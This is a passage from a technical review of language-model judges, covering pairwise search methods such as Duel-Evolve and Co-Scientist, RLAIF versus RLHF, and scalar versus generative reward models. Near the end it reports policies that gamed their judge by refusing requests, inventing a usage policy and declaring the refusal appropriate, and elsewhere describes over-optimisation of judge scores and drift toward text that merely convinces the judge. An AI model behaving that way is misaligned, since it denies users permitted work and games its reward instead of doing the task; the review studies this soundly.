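Duel-Evolve adapts Double Thompson Sampling, a method from 2016, to decide which candidates to compare. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws a random value for each option from the range consistent with the evidence, then tries the option with the highest draw. An option can get a high draw because it has done well or because little is known about it, so the method tests both strong and untried options. Double Thompson Sampling draws twice to choose the two options for a duel. Duel-Evolve instead draws once for each candidate, from a normal distribution with the candidate's fitted utility as its mean and the fitted variance, and pairs the candidates with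 the highest draws.

In the example above, the value drawn for B is higher than A's about 30% of the time after one loss and 13% of the time after three. If a new toast, C, joins the pool with a utility of 0 and a variance of 1, the value drawn for it is higher than A's about 31% of the time. The search will therefore spend more of its calls on C than on B, since B has already lost three times and C might be better than A.

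Duel-Evolve also stops comparing a candidate when an optimistic estimate of its utility is below a pessimistic estimate of the leader's. If both estimates used a margin of one standard deviation, B would drop out after its fifth straight loss to A. B's results stay in the data because they still help rate the candidates it met.

The search uses the same kind of draw to choose parents, and mixes in some recent candidates whose utilities are still uncertain. For a mathematics problem, Duel-Evolve gives the model six parents, each with its answer, reasoning and current utility. It describes them as drafts that may contain mistakes, and prompts the model for a critique and a better solution. Each generation adds 12 new solutions. When the budget runs out, Duel-Evolve returns the candidate with the highest utility.

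In MADE, the writing model received the judge's comments on what was missing. In Duel-Evolve's mathematics experiment, it receives only the utilities and must infer why one parent did better than another. For programming problems, Karlekar and colleagues add the judge's explanations of a recent win and a recent loss. The model can also pass notes of up to 500 characters to later generations.

### Results on problems with right answers

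Karlekar and colleagues tested Duel-Evolve on 150 multiple-choice questions from MathBench, 50 each from middle-school, high-school and college mathematics. The small model Gemma 3 4B wrote and judged all the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations. By generation 64 it had reached 94% overall, with 98% on middle-school questions and 92% on each of the other two levels.

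The strongest baseline was Feedback Descent, a 2025 method that also uses comparisons. Duel-Evolve's lead over it is 20 percentage points in the abstract and 22 in the results section, so Feedback Descent must have scored between 72% and 74%. Showing the model worked examples, taking a majority vote over several answers, and best-of-N all scored similarly and did somewhat worse than Feedback Descent. GEPA, which uses correct answers to improve the prompt, also did somewhat worse. Its best prompt reached only 67%, even on the questions used to choose it.

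Best-of-N is an informative control because it used the same pairwise judging and Bradley-Terry fit as Duel-Evolve, but no evolution. The comparison suggests that writing new solutions from good parents helped. However, Karlekar and colleagues don't report N, and Duel-Evolve generated 1,800 solutions per question over 150 generations, so some of the gain could come from generating more candidates.

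Feedback Descent also produced fewer solutions, since it writes one per round. But Duel-Evolve had reached 90% after ten generations, when it had added about 120 solutions to its starting pool. Feedback Descent had produced a similar number by the end of its run and was well behind, so the number of solutions probably doesn't explain Duel-Evolve's lead. Duel-Evolve did, however, also use many more calls for judging.

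The second test used 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. A program was correct only if it passed every hidden test. After 200 generations, Duel-Evolve had solved 37 problems (37.4%), over 12 points more than Feedback Descent or GEPA. The conference abstract of *Duel-Evolve* gives this lead as over 11 points. Best-of-N did better than both of those methods, so Duel-Evolve's lead over the strongest baseline was smaller.

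On programming tasks, the judge in Duel-Evolve had more guidance than the phrase "self-preferences" in the paper's title suggests. It could see how each program did on one to four public tests, and its prompt listed criteria in order of priority, from whether the program runs, through input handling and speed, to correctness. Karlekar and colleagues correctly say the method needs no hand-crafted scoring function, but they did write fairly detailed criteria for the judge.

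Both benchmarks provide the independent check that the OptAgent experiments lacked. The search never used the correct answers or hidden tests, so a rise in accuracy means that the solutions improved. But because solutions are either right or wrong, the benchmarks are also an easy case for pairwise judging. If two solutions give different answers to a mathematics question, at least one must contain a mistake, and a judge can look for it. Two toasts may differ without either containing a mistake, and the guests may still strongly prefer one. Neither benchmark tests whether the judge shares that kind of latent preference. WritingPreferenceBench comes closer to testing this, and prompted judges did little better than guessing on it.

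### Comparing prompts and defending a champion

Wu and colleagues' Prompt Duel Optimizer also uses Double Thompson Sampling. Unlike Duel-Evolve, which looks for the best answer to one problem, it looks for one prompt that works well across a whole task. In each duel, a model answers the same questions under two prompts, and the judge picks the better answer to each question, with the answers shown in random order.

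The system keeps a table of how often each instruction has beaten each of the others. It ranks instructions by Copeland score, the number of opponents that an instruction beats more than half of the time. Unlike Bradley-Terry, this method doesn't require preferences to fit on a single scale, but it makes less use of each verdict. If A beats B and B beats C, those results don't affect the estimate for A against C. For 50 instructions, the system must estimate 1,225 win rates, while Duel-Evolve would estimate 50 utilities.

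To set up a duel, the algorithm first finds the instructions that could still plausibly beat the most opponents. It draws a random win rate for each of their match-ups and selects the instruction with the most wins. It makes a second set of draws to find the opponent most likely to beat that instruction, leaving out opponents that have already clearly lost to it. At regular intervals, a language model rewrites the current leader and adds the new version to the pool.

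Wu and colleagues provide direct evidence that it matters which pairs the judge compares. On four question-answering tasks with 50 instructions each, they compared Double Thompson Sampling with random pairing and with another bandit algorithm. Double Thompson Sampling found better instructions than either, and sooner. The Duel-Evolve experiments don't include a version with random pairs, so they can't show how much its choice of pairs contributed.

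Prompt Duel Optimizer was the most accurate of five methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks with correct answers. Its lead was nearly 10 points on one task and about 8 on another, but less than 1 point on at least four. It did poorly on a task about geometric shapes, where the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was barely better than chance at telling which of two different answers was correct.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 20 instructions whose accuracy they already knew. With a perfect judge, the best instruction was in the lead by the fourth round, but when Llama judged the geometry task, the leading instruction was only about the sixth to eighth most accurate, however many rounds they ran. A good rule for choosing pairs can reduce the number of calls to the judge, but here it couldn't make up for a judge that often chose wrongly. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised the accuracy of the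 chosen instructions above that of a competing method.

*Feedback Descent* (2025) proposes a simpler search that keeps one output, the best so far. In its running example, the output is code that draws a unicorn. A model writes a new version of the code, and a judge compares the two pictures, picks one and explains how to improve on it. If the new version wins, it becomes the current best. Either way, the model uses this explanation and the earlier ones when it writes the next version.

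| | What it compares | What it keeps | How it chooses a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel-Evolve | Answers to one problem | A pool of candidates with utilities and variances | Random draws that favour strong or uncertain candidates |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | Instructions for a whole task | A pool of prompts and a table of wins | Random draws that favour likely winners and undecided match-ups |
| Feedback Descent | Versions of one output | The current best and a history of written feedback | Always the newest version against the current best |

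Feedback Descent needs only one comparison per new version, but a single wrong verdict can make it discard the best output it has found. Suppose the current unicorn is better than every new version, and the judge gets each comparison right 90% of the time. The chance that the unicorn survives 20 independent comparisons is 0.9^20, or about 12%. In Duel-Evolve, a wrong verdict would lower the unicorn's utility, but the unicorn would stay in the pool and could regain its position in later comparisons.

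This difference may explain part of Duel-Evolve's lead on MathBench. But the comparison is imperfect because Feedback Descent had no public code, and Karlekar and colleagues had to write their own version. Their version showed the model only its 15 most recent attempts.

### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

All of these methods can recover from random errors if they make enough comparisons. If a judge picks the better of two toasts 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 verdicts will be right about 85% of the time. But if the judge likes sentimental toasts more than the guests do, it will keep choosing a sentimental toast over a funnier and better one, whichever is shown first.

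The Bradley-Terry fit counts these consistent verdicts as evidence. Each loss lowers the funny toast's utility and shrinks the variance, and after enough losses the search stops considering it. The toasts selected as parents become more sentimental, and so do the new ones that the model writes from them. The variance measures uncertainty about which toast the judge prefers, so it can be very small even when the guests would choose the toast that the judge rejected.

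Karlekar and colleagues warn that the method will amplify systematic biases, such as a preference for confidence over correctness, because it relies entirely on the model's own preferences. They expect the problem to be worse in summarisation, dialogue and creative writing, where quality is subjective. They suggest combining several models or calibrating the judge against a small set of labelled examples, but they haven't tested either. Combining models would help only if the models had different biases.

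The wording of the mathematics prompt may add to this risk, since it has the judge choose the candidate with the most convincing reasoning. Convincing reasoning was usually correct on MathBench, as the 94% accuracy shows. A toast or a product review has no correct answer to limit how far the search drifts towards text that merely convinces the judge.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist, a system built on Google's Gemini models, proposes hypotheses for a scientist's research goal, criticises them and ranks them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and tests, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May 2026 that the research had been published in *Nature*. Scientists can eventually test a hypothesis in the laboratory, but the system has to choose which ones are worth testing before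 any results exist.

In Co-Scientist, every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. After a match, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser was rated higher. Under the usual formula with an illustrative step size of 32, a new hypothesis would gain 16 points by beating another rated 1200 and 24 by beating one rated 1400. Elo doesn't record a variance, so a rating of 1300 looks the same after three matches as after fifty. Co-Scientist partly compensates by giving new hypotheses priority for matches, along with those near the top. It also tends to pair similar hypotheses.

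For matches between lower-ranked hypotheses, the model makes a single comparison. For matches between top-ranked ones, it first writes a debate between imaginary scientists. Gottweis and colleagues compared the two prompts on 2,000 matches, reversing the order of the hypotheses. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the single-comparison prompt favoured whichever hypothesis came second, and the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. The system then writes new hypotheses by refining or combining the top-ranked ones. As in Duel-Evolve, a new hypothesis doesn't replace its parents and gets its own rating.

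Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten groups by when the system wrote them, and the later groups had higher ratings. As with OptAgent's fitness scores, the increase shows only that the system produced what its own judge preferred.

A better test used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Gottweis and colleagues treated each question as a research goal. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the highest-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. The tournament's judge can therefore recognise correct science to some degree, but a question with four options and a known answer is very different from an open research problem. The best refined answers were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best unrefined ones, but the confidence interval for this difference runs from −2 to 11 points, so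 this is only weak evidence that refinement helps.

Gottweis and colleagues had experts rank outputs from Co-Scientist and three ordinary models, OpenAI's o1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0, on only 11 research goals. The experts had set the goals themselves and didn't know which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank (2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst) and the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

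The experts as a group hardly distinguished between the four systems. Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is barely better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking, which has a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals. Its total advantage over chance was one and a half places across all 11 rankings, and the other three systems must have averaged about 2.55 if there were no ties.

The difference was much clearer when language models did the judging. In the tournament, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually rated well above those of the other models on 15 goals, including the 11 that the experts assessed. Four separate language-model judges also ranked Co-Scientist first. Gottweis and colleagues write that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings, and Co-Scientist did come first by both measures. But this agreement covers only the order of a few systems, and the experts'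 preferences are too weak to be strong evidence for it. Gottweis and colleagues call the evaluation small and ask for further studies.

The comparison also doesn't test whether experts prefer the higher-rated of two hypotheses for the same goal, which matters most for a tournament. Gottweis and colleagues don't report experts ranking hypotheses from the same tournament. In a separate study, oncologists gave high marks to 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer, but a colleague had already removed the implausible ones. Without low-rated proposals for comparison, those marks can't show whether the ratings were informative.

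Laboratory results provide the most independent evidence. Experts chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked ideas for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. In a second round, the system looked for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, and one of the three that experts selected was effective against several cell lines. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria also matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published.

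*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a later extension of the system that connects it to laboratory equipment, including a reactor for making new materials, according to a summary by DAIR.AI. Measurements from such equipment could correct a mistaken ranking. But in the leukaemia experiments, experts chose every drug from near the top of the list, and nobody tested low-ranked drugs for comparison, so the results can't show whether higher-rated drugs were more likely to succeed.

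## Asking the judge directly or training a reward model on its answers

When developers use a judge to train a policy rather than to guide a search, they can send the judge every output during training, or collect a fixed set of its choices beforehand and train a scalar reward model to imitate them. Researchers call the second method distillation, because a model that takes less compute to run learns to reproduce the answers of one that takes more.

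In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tried both methods at Google and had people assess the results. They used PaLM 2 models, which Google has long since replaced, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because the same small judge was used both to give rewards directly and to produce the answers that trained a reward model.

The idea of training on a model's choices came from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harmlessness. The researchers wrote 16 principles, one of which favours what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. For each pair of responses, they put a randomly chosen principle in the judge's prompt and recorded which response the judge preferred. They then trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these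 choices and 135,000 human choices about helpfulness. Crowd workers found the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness. But the comparison gave the new method an advantage, because the workers were told to penalise evasive answers, which the older human labels had probably rewarded. With too much training, the policy also added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

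### Three sources of reward

Lee and colleagues studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a conversation, and answering harmlessly. All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the experiments. The methods differed in where the reward came from:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learned from human choices. OpenAI had collected 92,000 pairs of summaries, and Anthropic had collected more than 40,000 pairs of answers for each of the conversation tasks.
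- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward model learned from the same pairs, but a much larger model, PaLM 2 L, made the choices.
- In direct RLAIF, there was no reward model. PaLM 2 XS scored each output as the policy wrote it.

To label a pair of summaries for RLAIF, the judge first writes out its reasoning and then answers "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues don't just record the answer. They take the probability that the model gives to each of the two tokens, repeat the process with the summaries in the opposite order, and average the results. Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average gives a soft label of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the reward model's loss becomes

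L = −0.6 · log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − 0.4 · log sigmoid(r_B − r_A).

This loss is smallest when sigmoid(r_A − r_B) is 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. A hard label of 1 for A and 0 for B would keep pushing the scores apart, even though the judge gave A a probability of only 0.6. Training on the soft label therefore preserves the strength of the judge's preference. This works less well if the judge's reasoning settles on one answer before the probabilities are taken. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities taken after written reasoning were close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by clamping them between 0.4 and 0.6.

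In direct RLAIF, the judge sees one output and rates it from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues again use the token probabilities, this time to compute an average score:

s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the judge gives a rating of 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.4 and 9 a probability of 0.1, the score is the weighted average, 7.6. Another summary, for which those probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, scores 7.5. The most likely rating is 7 in both cases, so using that rating alone would give the two summaries the same reward. The researchers then rescale the score to run from −1 to 1.

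Small differences in score matter because the policy learns from how an output's score compares with the score expected for that prompt. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge which gives every output in a group the same score adds nothing to the ranking within that group, and uses this to argue for trained reward models, which learn to separate outputs for the same problem. The proof doesn't show how often prompted judges do this, and averaging scores over the token probabilities makes exact ties unlikely.

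### What people preferred

Three human evaluators ranked each set of outputs from several policies, without ties. Lee and colleagues then calculated how often evaluators preferred one policy's output to another's. The trained policies tended to write longer summaries, so the researchers also estimated what the result would have been with summaries of equal length. The starting model is PaLM 2 XS before any reinforcement learning.

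| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF over starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| RLAIF with large judge over starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| RLAIF with small judge over starting model | 68% | 59% | Not tested |
| Direct RLAIF with small judge over starting model | 74% | 65% | 66% |
| RLAIF with large judge over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% |
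| Direct RLAIF over RLAIF, both with small judge | 60% | 56% | Not tested |

People liked the policies trained on the large judge's choices about as much as those trained on human choices, even though the reward models trained on the judge's choices were less accurate. On new pairs of summaries, the reward model trained on human choices picked the summary that people preferred 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the judge's choices. For helpful answers, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. In another test, Lee and colleagues changed only the judge's labelling prompt. The simpler prompt led to a more accurate reward model (77.9%), but evaluators preferred the policy trained with the less accurate one (74.2%) in 59% of comparisons. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was therefore a poor guide to which reward model would produce the better policy.

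On the harmlessness task, evaluators judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF policy's and 88% of the RLAIF policy's. Lee and colleagues didn't test direct RLAIF on this task. The results show that RLAIF made answers safer, but not that it served users better overall, because the evaluators didn't rate usefulness here. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered "I don't know" to every question would be harmless but useless.

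Direct RLAIF is also difficult to compare with RLHF, because evaluators didn't see their outputs side by side. Direct RLAIF's length-adjusted result of 65% looks better than RLHF's 61%, but in a separate round of evaluation RLHF reached 67% against the same kind of starting model. The evidence is stronger for the comparison between direct RLAIF and training a reward model on the judge's answers, because evaluators compared these two methods directly, with the small judge used for both. They preferred direct RLAIF in 60% of cases, which Lee and colleagues report is significantly different from an even split.

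### When the judge is no larger than the policy

A small policy trained by a large judge may improve because it is learning from a more capable model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes research that attributes many of the gains from RLAIF to this effect. In that research, training the small model on the stronger model's answers could work better than RLAIF.

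The experiments with the small judge show that a stronger model isn't always necessary. When labelling pairs of summaries, PaLM 2 XS agreed with people 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Yet evaluators preferred the policy trained on the small judge's choices to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% achieved with the large judge. In the test of direct RLAIF on helpful answers, the policy improved even though the judge was the same model as the starting policy, which suggests that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes.

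A larger judge can still help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied the size of the judge and the policy in creative writing, using judges trained for the task. When the judges gave a verdict without written reasoning, larger judges kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The gold evaluator was a language model, so the result doesn't show that human readers would notice the improvement.

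### Cost, fitting errors and stale reward models

A reward model reduces the number of calls to the judge. Labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries in both orders takes about 184,000 judgments, and the reward model can then score any number of outputs, using little compute for each. In direct RLAIF, the policy trained for eight passes over about 117,000 posts. If it wrote one summary per post in each pass, the judge had to score about 935,000 summaries, roughly five times the number of judgments needed to label the pairs. Each score took less compute than a pairwise label because the judge didn't write out its reasoning first, but training had to wait for each score.

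Training a reward model also lets a developer afford a better judge. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair with GPT-4 would cost $0.06 at 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. They used the large PaLM 2 model for labelling but the small one for direct RLAIF, to reduce computing costs. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between training a reward model on a good judge's answers and asking a worse judge directly.

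A reward model trained on a judge's answers can add errors of its own, but it can also remove some of the judge's. PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, while the reward model trained on its choices agreed on 74.2%. But the reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's choices reached 66.4%, higher than the judge's own 62.7%. The test sets differ because Lee and colleagues measured the judges only on pairs where people had a clear preference, but those pairs were probably easier, which would favor the judges. The small judge may have made many random errors that partly cancelled out when the reward model learned from tens of thousands of labels.

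A reward model can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Developers usually train it on outputs from the starting policy, but reinforcement learning then changes what the policy writes. Suppose the reward model was trained on short summaries, where mentioning more of the story was usually an improvement. As the policy learns to include more, it eventually writes summaries crammed with minor details. The reward model's training data has no examples of people or a judge rejecting such summaries, so it may keep giving them higher scores. Developers can label new outputs and retrain the reward model at intervals, but this takes time. A prompted judge avoids this problem because it wasn't trained on the old outputs, though it may still misjudge the new ones.

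Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF did better because it avoided both distillation and staleness, but they didn't measure either effect separately. In the summarization task, the reward model's training data also differed from the policy's summaries from the start of training, since OpenAI's pairs dated from 2020 and contained no text by PaLM 2. A reward model trained on the starting policy's summaries might have done better, even without later updates.

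The two methods also used the judge differently, with the reward model learning from pairwise choices and direct RLAIF using pointwise scores. PaLM 2 XS was especially bad at pairwise judging. In 56% of pairs, it preferred the same position after the summaries were swapped, nearly always the second. If it gave whichever summary came second a probability of 0.9, each summary would average 0.5 across the two orders, and the reward model would learn nothing from the label about which was better. Pointwise scoring avoids this problem, which could explain some of direct RLAIF's advantage.

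In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this explanation when they tested ten language models on human preferences about summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Pointwise scores agreed with people more often than pairwise choices in all 28 comparisons for which they had results. For Qwen2 7B, pointwise scores agreed with people 67.3% of the time on summaries and 72.1% on helpfulness, compared with 65.7% and 66.4% for pairwise choices. However, they calculated accuracy separately for each order of the answers and then averaged it, so position bias counted fully against pairwise judging. Averaging the probabilities before choosing, as Lee and colleagues did, might have reduced the gap.

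### Comparisons with newer models

It remains unclear whether direct judging still beats distillation, because the closest recent experiment changed both the method and the teacher. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two sources of reward on science questions with checklists. One was Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge each requirement directly. The other was a probe, a small trained component that reads the internal state of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The probe learned from GPT-4o's labels for 500 responses, which cost about $2.43.

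The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the prompted judge. Judging took 2.33 hours of computation with the probe and 24.98 hours with the prompted judge, although the saving in total training time was smaller. The probe's higher score is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found, but this wasn't a fair repeat of their test because GPT-4o both taught the probe and graded the final policies. The probe had therefore been trained on the preferences of the eventual grader. The experiment shows that a copy of one judge that takes little compute to run can be more useful than direct access to another judge. A proper repeat would use the same current model as both the direct judge and the probe's teacher, then have people compare the policies.

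Developers may choose distillation for speed alone. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a toolkit for training agents, recommends prompted judges mainly for evaluation after training. It argues that calling a judge for every output adds a long delay for a small improvement in the reward, and it provides a small distilled classifier for use during training.

Some recent evidence suggests that fresh judgments help. He and colleagues trained policies by direct preference optimisation, either on a fixed set of pairs or on pairs that the current policy wrote and a language model judged during training. The win rate against reference answers rose from 67.2% with fixed pairs to 78.5% with fresh ones on summaries, and from 81.3% to 89.8% on helpful answers. But GPT-4-Turbo judged these comparisons, and the average helpful answer grew from 275 to 654 characters, so some of the gain may reflect a preference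 for longer answers.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested more directly whether a judge's scores remain accurate as the policy changes. It used questions with known answers and recorded 25,600 answers in each training run. An ordinary judge gave a probability that each answer was correct, and the average gap between that probability and the true success rate was 0.141. A version designed for better calibration reduced the gap to 0.074, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. This suggests that a judge can stay calibrated as the policy changes when answers are either right or wrong, but the paper didn't test whether a judge would remain accurate on matters of taste.

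Another approach keeps the scalar reward model but updates it during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does this using the policy's current outputs, and its baselines include an unchanged reward model. This helps the reward model keep up with the policy without calling a large judge for every output. However, it can reinforce a mistake if the reward model's own scores help determine what it is trained on next.

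A reward model that accurately copies an judge's scores, and is kept up to date, also copies the judge's errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges on scores from the larger model gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with judges that gave only a score over-optimised that score, as measured by gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with judges that had also learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but they had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. Since gpt-oss-120b scored these refusals highly, using it directly during training could have rewarded them too.

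## Scalar and generative reward models trained on the same preferences

A developer who has recorded people's choices can train either a scalar or a generative reward model on them. Many published comparisons also change the data or the base model, so a difference in results may have nothing to do with the type of reward model. A few experiments from 2026 keep most of these factors fixed.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained three evaluators from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices that covers general requests, coding, science and several languages. It also tested Qwen3-32B itself as a simulated judge.

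| Evaluator | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judge, scoring one answer at a time | 76.8% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| Scalar reward model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Generative reward model, pairwise | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| Generative reward model, pointwise | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

Both generative models were five to six points more accurate than the scalar one. The untrained judge also did slightly better than the scalar model. This suggests that much of the generative models' advantage comes from the base model's ability to reason in writing, which a scalar model lacks. Reasoning is also especially useful on these benchmarks. JudgeBench consists of problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where a judge can often find the worse answer by working through the problem.

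The advantage of generative reward models is less clear when they are tested against human choices. Song and colleagues list published results on 10,200 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. DeepSeek's scalar and generative models each have 27 billion parameters and were trained on 237,000 examples. The scalar model matched 68.3% of the human choices and the generative model 64.7%. The scalar model also led on pairs with checkable answers, 66.7% to 59.8%, so its lead isn't limited to matters of taste. On RewardBench, the generative model led 86.0% to 81.7%.

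### A more accurate judge, but not a better policy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*RRC*, 2026) tested whether a reward model that ranks answers more accurately also trains a better policy. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on about 40,500 HelpSteer3 preferences. The generative model was clearly more accurate at picking the better of two answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each reward model and had GPT-5 compare each resulting policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

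The policy won 30.5% of comparisons after training with the scalar model and 31.4% after training with the generative one. The 0.9-point difference is well within the sampling error for 805 prompts. The policy won 31.2% after training with SimPO, which uses recorded choices without any reward model.

The generative model had an advantage in this experiment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained both models on the same preferences from HelpSteer3, but they also trained the generative model on the explanations that annotators wrote for their choices. This makes it more surprising that the two policies performed almost equally well.

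### Why confidence makes a poor reward

The problem lies in how developers turn a pairwise verdict into a reward. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and one reference answer. The generative model compares each answer with the reference, and the reward is the probability that it gives to the token for "this answer is better". Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, then converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

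advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four wedding toasts, A to D, from best to worst. Their probabilities of beating the reference are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, and their advantages are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73. Training reinforces the first three toasts almost equally, although A may be much better than C.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If the judge gives the four toasts probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 of beating the reference, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had clearly lost.

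A judge's probabilities bunch near 0 and 1 when it reasons in writing first, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that in a related generative model that judged single answers, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9.

Leaving out the reasoning spreads the probabilities but raised the AlpacaEval result by only one point, to 32.4%. Even when well spread, the probabilities measure confidence rather than quality, as do the yes-or-no scores in the story search by Bradley and colleagues.

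### Rewards from a small tournament

Wang, Zhu and colleagues address this by using the generative model only for ranking. In self-competitive ranking, the model compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer earns 0.1 for every win. Four toasts form six pairs. If the judge ranks them consistently, A wins three comparisons, B two, C one and D none.

| Toast | Probability of beating the reference | Resulting advantage | Wins | Reward | Resulting advantage |
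|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.02 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training now favours A over B and discourages C, which the probabilities had encouraged.

The judge's verdicts can also form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D, then A, B and C have two wins each. To break the tie, the researchers have the judge compare each pair eight times, then accept the results in order of margin, largest first. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The algorithm places A above B, then B above C, and drops C's win over A because it would complete the cycle. Leaving out this tie-breaking step lowered the AlpacaEval result by 0.6 points with a 3B reward model and by 1.9 with an 8B one.

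Wang, Zhu and colleagues claim that the number of wins also reflects how far apart two answers are in quality, but this isn't true of a consistent judge. Four toasts that differ by a few words would receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and so would four that range from excellent to dreadful. Breaking the cycles guarantees this equal spacing, so the method preserves the order of the answers but discards the size of the differences.

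A second version, anchor-guided ranking, can retain some of that information. It compares each answer with a set of anchors that a reference model writes before training. With eight anchors, A and B might each beat seven, C four and D none, for rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Two toasts of similar quality can now receive the same reward. Because the anchors don't change as the policy improves, a reward of 0.7 keeps roughly the same meaning throughout training.

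### Results with the new rewards

The table shows how often the trained policy won against the older GPT-4 model, with GPT-5 as the judge. Arena-Hard v2 is a harder set of 500 requests from real users. In these runs, the policy reasoned in writing before it answered, and the reward models saw only the answer.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B reward model | Arena-Hard v2, 3B | Arena-Hard v2, 8B |
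|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Generative, probability | 31.4% | 35.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Generative, wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Generative, wins over anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% | 9.8% | 11.0% |

On AlpacaEval, counting wins within the group beat the probability reward by 5.0 points with the smaller reward model and by 2.9 with the larger one. The pattern was similar when Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a different policy, Qwen2.5 7B. The gain didn't come from making more calls to the judge. When the researchers used the same number of calls to average probabilities, the 3B result was 30.1%, and a majority vote over repeated judgments reached 32.8%.

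The experiments lack a control that would rank a group of answers by their scalar scores and reward each answer by how many others rank below it, which could be done without extra compute. This control would show how much of the generative model's 5.9-point lead over the scalar model comes from evenly spaced rewards and how much from its more accurate rankings.

GPT-4o chose which checkpoint of each policy to keep, and GPT-5 judged the final answers, so no people took part in the evaluation. Policies that improved at chat didn't always improve on tests of knowledge. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, the starting policy scored 55.4. The score fell to 52.3 after training with the 3B scalar model and to 54.4 when the reward was wins within the group. With eight votes per comparison, it rose to 56.7.

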